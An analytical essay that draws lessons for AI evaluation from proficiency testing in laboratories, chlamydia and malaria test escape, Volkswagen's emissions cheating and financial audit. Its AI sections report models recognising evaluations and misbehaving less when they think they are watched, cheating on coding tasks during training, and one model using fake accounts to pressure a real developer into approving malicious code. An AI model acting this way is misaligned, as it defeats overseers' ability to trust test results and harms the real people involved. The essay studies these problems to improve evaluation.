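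### What regulation achieved

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) made proficiency testing compulsory for many tests in the United States, with penalties for laboratories that fail. The original plan was to set target values with reference methods, but this proved impossible, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*. Organisers usually use an average of the participants' results instead. As a result, for many substances, the law came to reward laboratories for agreeing with each other, although it was intended to improve accuracy.

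Grading laboratories against their peers also makes failure rates a poor measure of progress. For some tests, a laboratory passes if its result is within three standard deviations of its peers' average. If results follow a bell curve, about 99.7% will be within that limit, however widely they are scattered. The whole group could become twice or half as precise, and the failure rate would hardly change.

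Nobody seems to have published a consistent series of proficiency test failures for all American laboratories since CLIA, so evidence has to come from narrower surveys. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* covers results from 2004 to 2014 on four types of test for inherited disorders of metabolism. Laboratories performed better in more recent rounds, and a minority of them made most of the errors. The improvement is consistent with a benefit from proficiency testing, but all the laboratories took part, so there was no comparison group.

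Results improved much more in international proficiency testing for human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer. *Global Performance of Human Papillomavirus Typing, Screening, and Evaluation* reports that the share of fully correct sets of results rose from 26% in 2008 to 81% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of sets produced with commercial tests rose from 60% to 89%. Laboratories may have improved because proficiency testing exposed their mistakes, because they bought better tests, or because weak laboratories stopped taking part. The fully correct share also fell from 68% in 2017 to 47% in 2019 before recovering, so comparing only those two years would have suggested that the programme was failing.

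A German comparison of HbA1c and glucose testing gives slightly better evidence about the cause. After one survey organiser introduced commutable blood samples for HbA1c in 2015, results became less scattered for two of three types of method by 2022. *Quality assessment of glucose measurement with regard to epidemiology and clinical management* found no such change for glucose. But glucose results may already have been about as consistent as the instruments allowed, and there are no comparable HbA1c samples from before 2015 to show whether the scatter was already decreasing.

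Laboratories may also perform differently on survey samples than on patient samples. *The implementation of an external quality assurance method for point-of-care tests* compared Tanzanian clinics' scores on syphilis test samples with their accuracy on routine patients. One clinic scored 79% on the test samples but detected only 37.5% of infected patients. Another had the lowest score, 64%, but did well with its patients. Staff may take more care with a sample they know is a test, or the samples may be easier or harder than real cases.

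Most of the improvement in HbA1c testing came before federal law regulated the test. Genzen and Sacks report that CAP moved from peer-group to reference grading in 2007, allowing results to differ from the target by up to 15%, and tightened the limit to 6% by 2014. Laboratories could see which instruments did well, and manufacturers wanted their business. Federal proficiency rules have covered HbA1c only since January 2025, and their limit is 8%, although more than 95% of participants already met the 6% limit. Regulators chose the looser limit partly because the rule also had to work for surveys with non-commutable samples.

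Professional standards and competition between manufacturers therefore contributed more to early progress than coercive pressure, although CAP also accredits laboratories and so had some power over them. CAP still gives laboratories a second grade using its own 6% limit, even though the legal limit is weaker. Accredited laboratories that use its HbA1c survey can meet an accreditation requirement by reviewing that grade.

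### Where there is no reference method

HbA1c is a molecule, so a blood sample contains a certain amount of it however a laboratory measures it. An AI model's ability to attack a network depends on its tools, how many attempts it gets, how long it can work and which network it faces, so there is no single amount to measure. Two evaluators who report 40% and 60% may both be right about different quantities, like the laboratories that reported different forms of sugar-coated haemoglobin in 1993.

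AI evaluators also mostly lack a reference method, as do laboratories for some blood tests. None exists for soluble transferrin receptor, a protein in the blood, so *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* used the average of three measurement procedures as its target. That average had some independent support, because the three procedures came within about 20% of the stated values of a World Health Organization material, while the other procedures were off by about 75–230%. If AI evaluators simply averaged their own results, they would have no independent values to check the average against.

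AI evaluators could agree to measure a narrow quantity, such as the share of 20 attack steps that a model completes on a specified network with given tools in eight hours. They could then use different software and scoring programs and check whether their results agree. This would be useful, but it would not show how dangerous the model is. A nine-year trial connected HbA1c values to the harm patients suffered, but no comparable evidence connects scores on a simulated network to the damage a model does in use.

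Even a well-standardised measurement can mislead people about what they want to know. *Whole Blood Donation Affects the Interpretation of Hemoglobin A1c* used three certified instruments of different kinds to study people who had given blood. Donors have more new red cells, which have had less time to collect sugar, so an accurate HbA1c result can still be a poor guide to a donor's blood sugar. Adding more HbA1c instruments, however accurate, wouldn't solve this, and a doctor would have to measure blood sugar in another way.

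The nearest AI equivalent of a reference method might be a slow, expensive evaluation in which several expert teams spend weeks using different methods to get the best performance they can from one model. If the teams get the model to complete 60% of a set of tasks under agreed limits, and a popular quick test gives 30%, then every evaluator who uses the quick test is probably underestimating the model, even if their results agree. As with blood samples, a few such checks could reveal a shared error in a widely used test.

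Those checks would need models that behave like the ones people use. Models with planted flaws may not, and nobody has established when they are commutable. Until somebody does, a test that finds planted flaws is like a laboratory method checked only on processed serum, and its accuracy on ordinary models remains unknown.

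## When what is tested adapts to the standard test

Bacteria, cars and AI models can adapt to the test, unlike a patient's sodium level, which stays the same whichever instrument the laboratory buys. Once most testers rely on one method, anything it misses has an advantage almost everywhere and tends to become more common. The method may still work well on the cases it was designed for, so its record continues to look good.

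What is tested can adapt to a standard test through selection, design or learning. In selection, whatever the test misses survives and spreads, without anyone intending it. In design, someone who knows the test builds a product to do well on it. In learning, an AI model learns the test's tasks, or the signs that a test is under way, during training.

Selection can start from a small advantage. Suppose 1% of infections come from a strain that a test misses. Each case of the ordinary strain leads to one new case on average, but a case of the missed strain goes untreated for longer and leads to 1.2. After 20 rounds of infection, the missed strain accounts for 28% of cases. If only half the clinics use that test and the rest use one that finds both strains, each case of the missed strain leads to about 1.1 new cases on average, and the strain reaches only 6%. The earlier calculations of overlapping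 misses treated the share of hard cases as fixed, but here it grows, and it grows faster when more testers use the same method.

### A chlamydia variant in Sweden

Laboratories detect chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterium, by copying a stretch of its DNA until there is enough to measure. In 2006 most Swedish counties used tests from Abbott or Roche. A new variant lacked 377 letters of DNA in the stretch that both tests copied, so neither could find it. Other counties used a test from Becton Dickinson, which copies a different stretch and so still detected the variant.

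*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compares the two groups of counties. It also reports retests of samples from 12 counties, using methods that could detect the variant.

| | Counties using Abbott or Roche | Counties using BD |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests, first half of 2004 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Positive tests, first half of 2005 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
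| Positive tests, first half of 2006 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Variant's share of chlamydia cases, late 2006 and early 2007 | 20–64% | 7–19% |

The falling share of positive tests could have been mistaken for a fall in infections. It also understated the problem, because the variant was adding infections that the test missed. If 6.7% of tests are positive and the variant causes 40% of infections, about 11% of the people tested are infected. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. Some of the untreated infections led to infertility and ectopic pregnancies.

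The counties did not choose their tests at random, so the comparison is not an experiment. The variant may have been in Dalarna, the county with the 64% share, for longer than elsewhere, and Herrmann and colleagues could not rule out that it had some other advantage over ordinary chlamydia. But the two ranges don't overlap, and positive tests fell only where laboratories used tests that could not detect the variant. Selection by the test would produce both results.

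Two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, noticed the variant because chlamydia cases in Halland County had unexpectedly fallen by 25%. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how they tested samples with their usual Abbott test and another that copies a gene elsewhere in the bacterium's DNA. The second test found infections that the first had missed. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* cites an estimate that the variant emerged between 2000 and 2002, so it had probably been around for at least four years by the time they noticed it.

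Abbott and Roche released tests with a second target in 2008, but older kits stayed in use. By then, organisers of Belgian proficiency testing knew to check for the Swedish variant, and they sent laboratories eight samples of it between 2008 and 2012. Only 307 of 401 answers were correct, according to *External Quality Assessment for the Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis in Urine*.

In 2019 a different variant that escaped another company's test turned up in Finland. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that it was also in Örebro, Sweden, where the main test had missed two of 158 cases (1.3%). A second test from the same company, which detects a different target, found them.

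### Malaria parasites without the protein

Rapid malaria tests show a coloured line if a drop of blood contains a certain protein. In Africa, most tests for falciparum malaria, the deadliest kind, detect a protein called HRP2. Some parasites have lost the gene for it.

Eritrea began using rapid tests in 2006. According to *Rapid diagnostic tests failing to detect Plasmodium falciparum infections in Eritrea* (Berhane, Russom and colleagues, 2017), five of the country's six regions reported a fairly large number of patients in 2015 who tested negative although staff could see falciparum parasites in their blood under a microscope. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* recounts that investigators suspected faulty tests or careless use, but found neither.

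Researchers then examined parasites from 50 infected patients at two hospitals. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports that the parasites lacked the HRP2 gene in 21 of 26 patients at one hospital (81%) and 10 of 24 at the other (42%). The samples were small and came from one part of the country, but Eritrea stopped relying on HRP2 tests.

The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests once missing HRP2 genes cause about 5% of falciparum cases to test negative. The threshold is above zero because the alternative tests are generally less sensitive, so a country that switched at 1% might miss more patients than before. A survey of 12,572 people along Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan estimated the share at 9.7%, and even the low end of the margin of error was well above 5%.

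That survey, *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, also found that one particular deletion of the gene had recently spread through every region sampled. It attributes the spread to health workers treating patients who test positive, which kills ordinary parasites and spares those the test misses. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that parasites without the gene were circulating before HRP2 tests came into wide use, so the tests did not create the deletions. The tests probably favoured these parasites, but nobody can say exactly how much of the spread they caused.

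### Flaws that survive repeated testing

AI models don't infect anyone, but developers also remove what their tests find and keep what their tests miss. Take the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, 800 easy to find and 200 hard, and suppose a developer fixes every flaw that an evaluation reveals before running it again:

| Round | Flaws present | Flaws found | Hard flaws, as a share of those present |
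|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 70 | 80% |
| 3 | 130 | about 27 | 98% |

The developer has made the model much safer, which is a good reason to keep testing. But the number of flaws found has fallen by 97%, while the number present has fallen by only 87%. The evaluation found 80% of the flaws in the first round and 21% in the third, although its tasks and scoring stayed the same. If other evaluators use the same method, their low counts will seem to confirm the developer's. An evaluator with a different method could detect what the standard one misses, as Ripa and Nilsson did.

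### One driving cycle for Europe

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the European Union, a national authority has to approve it. Until 2017 the official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide came from one laboratory procedure, the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of gentle acceleration, steady speeds and stops. Approval in one country was valid in all the others. A second approval would only have repeated any error, since every authority used the same cycle.

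The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. Real fuel use was about 9% above the official figure for new cars in 2001 and about 42% above it in 2015. Over the same period, the average official emissions of new cars fell 29%, from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to 120. Adjusted for the gap, emissions fell 8%, from about 185 grams to 170, so most of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

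Much of this was legal. Carmakers could prepare the test car carefully, and they had reason to choose technology that suited the test cycle. For instance, an engine that switches off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with many long stops than on a motorway. The rules also tied carbon dioxide targets to the test result, so a gram saved in the laboratory was worth as much to a carmaker as a gram saved on the road.

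Volkswagen went further and broke the law. The ICCT had commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads in 2013, using portable equipment. The ICCT expected American diesels to be clean. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed the standard laboratory test, but on some routes they emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road test was not impossibly hard.

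American regulators pursued the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions for more than a year before Volkswagen admitted, in September 2015, that its software detected the laboratory test and turned up the emission controls during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and they would have kept passing the usual laboratory tests however many times regulators ran them.

The EU introduced a new laboratory cycle in 2017 and added an on-road test for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The gap between official and real-world fuel use shrank but did not close. According to the European Commission, fuel meters in cars first registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel models used about a fifth more fuel than their official figures. Regulators can now use the meters to track the gap, which the old system left to outsiders.

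### How often models recognise a test

AI models can also behave differently in a test without anyone programming them to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can come from training, which includes a great deal of text about AI testing and many artificial tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because the model might suspect a test almost as often in real conversations.

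Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which an AI investigator examines text descriptions of the model's internal activity and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

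What models write about being tested is a poor substitute for such measurements. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives AISI's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness fell by about four-fifths, when it rose.

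Anthropic describes a similar case in its report on Mythos 5.1. In a conversation that simulated many months, the model gave careful advice to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but descriptions of the model's internal activity repeatedly referred to a scored exercise. In other cases the model internally represented the situation as fake and still did the wrong thing, so awareness does not always make a model look better. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

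### What recognition does to a score

If r is the share of tests that a model recognises, then

measured misbehaviour = r × (rate in recognised tests) + (1 − r) × (rate in unrecognised tests)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.4%. Its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 90% of tests, so they will measure 2.8%. Misbehaviour will appear to have fallen by two-thirds to every evaluator who uses the test, but people who use the model for real work will see no improvement.

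In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

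OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real work. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

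These results suggest that a recognition rate alone can't correct a score. An evaluator also needs to know what the model takes the test to be about and how it behaves outside tests. OpenAI has started to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly, as fuel meters do for cars. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in deployment and adversarial auditing alongside fixed evaluations.

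Without such a comparison, people can disagree about what an improvement means. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic examined the incident, but that the two organizations disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested.

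The incident also shows that a model can mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning dismisses the situation as a simulation. That seems right, since a model that reasons this way in a test could do the same in real use.

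### What training teaches about tests

Training can reward a model for satisfying a test instead of doing the task, because developers often use automatic scoring to decide which attempts to reinforce. Anthropic had another model check for attempts in which Mythos 5.1 sought answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On one large family of coding tasks, cheating that succeeded and was rewarded made up about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. But on the environments that Mythos 5.1 and recent models had in common, the checker flagged roughly 20–28% of each model's attempts as trying to cheat, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The low rate of rewarded cheating is encouraging, but it counts only the cheating that the checker recognised. Any cheating that got past both the scoring and the checker was reinforced without appearing in the figures.

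Public test tasks can also leak into training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions, its answers and discussions of both. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve half of the rest. It would score 65% on the benchmark but only 50% on new questions of the same difficulty.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 by writing about 1,200 new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new questions, and models that were better at reproducing the old ones tended to show larger gaps. The best models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so the fact that a question is on the internet does not prove that it inflates a score. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the newer version of ExploitBench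 is harder to interpret because the newer tasks may be more difficult.

The direction of the error depends on the evaluation. Leaked hacking tasks make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may at least lead to more caution. Leaked tests of honesty or restraint make it look safer, because it can learn the expected answer to each dilemma without becoming more honest elsewhere. Evaluators can replace tasks or keep them private, but new tasks cost money and outsiders can't check private ones. Shared benchmarks are the most exposed, since many people need copies and developers have the most to gain from doing well on them.

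### Does a uniform format give the test away?

If models recognise tests by a familiar format, a common standard would make every evaluation easier to recognise. But if they recognise tests because the situations are implausible, it would make little difference whether evaluators shared a format or used different ones.

The best evidence so far suggests that varying the scenarios doesn't prevent a model from recognizing a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 drew on about 2,100 largely handwritten scenarios, from routine use to serious misconduct, and awareness of being tested still shaped a choice in 35% of the transcripts examined. But the scenarios were less varied than their number suggests, because the same few investigator models ran them all, mostly in English and often in similar simulated computers. Anthropic warns that flaws in those simulations can reveal the test to the model.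 The audit varied the tasks much more than the testing tools, so it can't show whether the tools revealed the test.

To measure whether familiarity with a test's format helps a model recognise that it is being tested, a developer could start with two copies of the same partly trained model and two equally realistic formats, A and B. The formats need to be equally realistic because a model might recognise a standard test more often than an unusual one simply because the standard test is less realistic. The developer would train one copy on many tests in format A and the other on the same tasks in format B, then give both copies new tasks in both formats. Suppose the copy trained on A recognises 70% of tests in format A and 50% in format B, while the other copy does the reverse. Familiarity with a format then adds 20 percentage points to the recognition rate. If each copy instead recognises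 about 60% of tests in either format, something other than familiarity with the format explains how they recognise tests.

The experiment would also need records of real use, to show how often each copy mistakes ordinary work for a test, and it would need to measure misbehaviour as well as test recognition. If familiarity with a format made copies recognise tests more often but did not change their behaviour, a standard format would do little harm. If misbehaviour fell only in the familiar format, evaluators would have good reason to keep using several formats and to distrust a good score in the one developers train on most.

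## Financial audit: checklists, inspection and second auditors

A dishonest finance director can evade an audit on purpose, unlike bacteria, which escape a test by accident. The director knows roughly what the auditors will check and may once have been an auditor.

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to affect a reader's decisions. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) defines audit quality as the degree to which audited accounts are free of such misstatements, though auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Fraud is harder to find than an honest mistake, such as counting an invoice twice, because someone has forged documents or told the staff what to say to hide it. Fraud is also rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies commit fraud, and that a warning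 sign appears at eight of them and at 5% of the honest ones. The sign then appears at about 58 companies, of which about 50 are honest. An auditor who follows up such signs will usually find an innocent explanation, and may come to expect one every time.

### Two experiments with checklists

By the 1980s some auditors were using questionnaires that listed warning signs of fraud, or "red flags", such as managers who had been dishonest with them. Karen Pincus tested one in an experiment published in 1989. She asked auditors to judge the risk of fraud from written material about a company, which had committed fraud in one case and had not in another. Some auditors had the questionnaire, and the others decided for themselves what to look for.

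The questionnaire led auditors to consider more warning signs and to differ less in which ones they considered. Auditors with and without it made about the same judgements of the honest company, but those without it judged the fraudulent company better.

A likely reason is what psychologists call dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. If a company shows three serious warning signs and the questionnaire has 40 questions, the auditor answers "no" 37 times, and the company starts to look fairly safe. An auditor without the list may think only about the three signs.

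Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested a risk checklist and a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made plan of checks. They gave 69 auditors a real fraud case in which the American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had taken action. Some auditors had a checklist based on the risk categories in the auditing standard of the time, and some had none. Some also had a standard programme, while others had to design their checks from scratch. Asare and Wright compared each auditor's plan with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and measured how inclined the auditor was to consult a fraud specialist.

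Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective checks than those without it, and were no more willing to consult a specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult a specialist, but the checks they planned were no more effective. Even a checklist that raised auditors' suspicions might therefore achieve little unless someone with the right skills then took over.

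Neither experiment shows that checklists make real audits worse. The second had 69 auditors, so each comparison had only about 35 people in each group, and they all worked on one case. Because the company in that case was fraudulent, an auditor who suspected every company would have seemed to perform well. Pincus's experiment guards against this problem by including an honest company. But auditors working from a written case cannot question the finance director or check the stock in a warehouse. A checklist may also be more useful over several weeks of real work, when people get tired and forget things, than in a short exercise. And since both experiments were about fraud, they did not test whether a checklist helps auditors notice unintentional errors, such as an invoice counted twice.

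### What inspection changed

After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mainly by risk, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, without repeating the audit. Inspection therefore makes the standard of evidence more uniform but leaves auditors considerable freedom over how to meet it.

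Researchers cannot isolate the effect of inspection from American data alone, because every American auditor of a listed company is subject to inspection and the programme began alongside the Act's other reforms (Phillip Lamoreaux, *Blind Spots*, early conference abstract). But some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

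Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses (serious flaws in a company's safeguards against accounting errors) than auditors it could not inspect. They also issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, and their clients showed fewer signs of having manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, so the auditors open to inspection were probably not just better from the start. The pattern held whether or not an auditor's own country had a regulator.

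These are signs of stricter auditing, not counts of errors found, and one of them, the going-concern opinion, is doubtful. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* (Aobdia) checked several common measures against the PCAOB's own findings. Going-concern opinions were associated with more audit deficiencies, perhaps because some auditors use the warning to protect themselves. Lamoreaux's results on material weaknesses and manipulated profits are therefore better evidence. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) found that investors responded more strongly to news about profits once public oversight began. This suggests that investors trusted the accounts more, but they might have done so even if auditors were missing as much as before.

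*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines audits of companies' internal controls, which are safeguards against accounting errors. An auditor who finds a material weakness in these controls has to issue an adverse opinion. The table gives the paper's figures for the Big Four, the largest audit firms.

| Year | Adverse opinions, all clients | Adverse opinions, clients that later corrected their accounts | Inspected audits with deficient work on controls |
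|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10.0% | 19.9% | not available |
| 2007 | 6.3% | 13.8% | not available |
| 2010 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2013 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 32.7% |

In November 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for these audits, which critics considered wasteful, with one that let auditors concentrate on the main risks and drop unnecessary procedures. Adverse opinions continued to fall. Companies may have improved their controls, and the decline had started before the change. But adverse opinions also became much rarer among companies that should have received them because their accounts were wrong. More freedom for auditors did not improve detection here, and may have made it worse.

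From 2010 the inspectors concentrated on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on clients' internal controls. DeFond and Lennox analysed 13,933 opinions from the next few years. Since there were no uninspected American auditors, they compared audit firms with high and low rates of deficient audits. When the share of audits found deficient in a firm's latest inspection rose from 2.7% to 38.5%, the predicted chance that it would give a client an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. The estimate allows for lasting differences between audit firms and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

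Inspection seems to have improved the particular work that inspectors criticised. Several findings suggest that firms were not issuing more adverse opinions just to look strict. Companies that had misstated their accounts were more likely to get an adverse opinion after their auditor had received a critical report. Fees rose at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, as one would expect if they were doing more work. Firms that issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no clear effect on its opinions about controls.

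Even after the improvement, 91% of the Big Four's clients with misstated accounts received a clean opinion on their controls in 2013. The inspectors' own figures are also a poor guide to progress. The share of audits they found deficient rose more than eightfold while auditors were getting better at spotting weak controls, because the inspectors had started to look harder. Firms can also prepare for inspections as they would for any other test. According to Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles*, leaked information gave KPMG's auditors an advantage before an annual inspection, and both KPMG and the PCAOB dismissed people over it.

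### Similar accounts and similar mistakes

Auditing standards are fairly general, so each large firm writes detailed rules for its own staff. Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2014), in *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, call the result "audit style". They compared pairs of American companies in the same industry and year, from 1987 to 2011. They looked mainly at accruals, the parts of profit not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Accruals require judgement, so an auditor's rules can affect them.

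Two companies with the same Big Four auditor had more similar accruals than two companies with different Big Four auditors. The average effect was about 0.1% of a company's total assets, but an analysis of companies that changed auditor suggested about 0.4%. The typical company's operating profit was 7.3% of its assets, so a shift of 0.4% of assets would change its profit by about 5.5%. The evidence of this effect among smaller audit firms was weak and inconsistent, perhaps because they have less money to spend on detailed rules.

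Comparable accounts can still be wrong. Suppose two airlines with the same auditor both overstate their profits by $10 million in the same way. Their accounts are comparable. If the auditor notices the error at only one airline and makes that airline correct it, the accounts become less comparable but more accurate overall. Francis and colleagues did not test whether audit style improves the quality of accounts, but they expected each firm's approach to "systematically detect or not detect the same client errors". Auditors at the same firm would therefore tend to miss the same errors.

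*Auditor Style and Common Disclosure Issues* (Baugh and Schmardebeck, 2023) found evidence of this in the comment letters that the SEC sends after reviewing companies' filings. Clients of the same Big Four firm tended to have the same issues, and became more alike the longer they kept their auditor. There was also some evidence that companies that changed auditors developed the issues common among the new auditor's clients. A letter does not always mean that the auditor made a mistake, since the SEC may only want an explanation. But because SEC staff look for problems, they can find ones that an audit firm has missed across all its clients by following its own rules.

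The study began as a dissertation, *Auditor Style and Common Disclosure Deficiencies* (Baugh, 2017), which explains why firms accept this risk. A central rule may lead to fewer mistakes, but each mistake spreads. Suppose 100 local auditors each decide how their client should report a certain kind of lease, and 10% get it wrong. The firm will have about ten bad sets of accounts. If its head office decides for everyone and has a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected number of bad sets falls to three, but either no client's accounts are wrong or all 100 are. Each Big Four firm had its own set of deficiencies, and the sets were about equally severe, so Baugh's results do not necessarily mean that one firm was worse than another overall.

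### Two firms, one report

In a joint audit, two firms share responsibility for the work and sign a single report. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966, and Denmark required them from 1930 until 2005. Supporters hope that the second firm will notice what the first missed, and that two firms will find it easier than one to stand up to the client who pays them. Because each firm has its own rules and habits, requiring joint audits is the closest auditing comes to requiring variety by law.

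*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which a second audit firm may add nothing, because each firm is tempted to rely on the other's work. As a simplified example, suppose each unit of evidence reduces the expected losses from an undetected error by $10,000, and a large firm's first unit costs $1,000, its second $2,000 and so on. If the firm works alone and bears all the losses, it gathers ten units. If two large firms share the losses equally, each gains only $5,000 from a unit and stops after five. Together they still gather ten units, but at a lower total cost.

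Now suppose the second firm is small, bears 20% of the losses and pays twice as much for evidence. It gains $2,000 from each unit, so it gathers only one. The large firm gains $8,000 from each and gathers eight, for a total of nine. Deng and colleagues' model likewise finds that two large firms produce evidence as precise as one does, while a large and a small firm together produce less precise evidence. This matters because the European Commission had considered requiring large companies to hire at least one firm from outside the Big Four. However, my example treats all evidence as interchangeable, so it ignores any benefit from a firm that looks in different places.

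A later model by Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani also found that dissimilar firms are the most likely to rely on each other's work, but that joint audits can improve quality and reduce costs if the firms' skills complement each other well enough. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm with an interest in joint audits, quotes the model.

Joint auditors also don't necessarily do the work twice. In *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry, Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021) report that in France both firms assess the risks and make broad comparisons, but they divide the detailed checks and then review each other's share. Suppose each firm misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent. Two complete audits would miss 4%. If the firms instead divide the checks, and each catches a quarter of the other's misses in review, they will miss 15%.

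Some companies' joint auditors divided the work unevenly. *Joint audit in France* (2022), by the French audit regulator H3C, reports that an imbalance made the law ineffective in some cases. The regulator now accepts a split of hours and fees up to 60–40 as balanced unless there is evidence to the contrary, and never accepts 90–10. Danish law had no specific rule on how to divide the work, according to *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by H3C's successor, H2A.

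### What the second auditor found

Most of the studies Dijkgraaf and colleagues reviewed found that joint audits cost more but did not improve quality. Denmark is a useful comparison because it ended its joint audit requirement for all listed companies at once. Only 24% kept a joint audit, according to Lobo et al. (2013). A study of Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 found that joint audits were associated with higher fees but not with better accounts. A comparison of France with Italy and Britain also found no difference in quality. One Swedish study found better quality, but joint audits are voluntary in Sweden, so careful companies may have been more likely to choose them.

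Many of these studies measured quality by abnormal accruals, the part of accruals that a company's circumstances don't seem to explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign of manipulated profits. But if a second auditor uncovered one serious fraud in 500 companies, the average for all 500 would hardly change. The studies are therefore poor evidence about rare frauds, though they are good evidence against a large general improvement. The French regulator argues that France has had fewer accounting scandals than similar countries. However, there have been too few scandals for a reliable comparison, and undiscovered frauds aren't counted.

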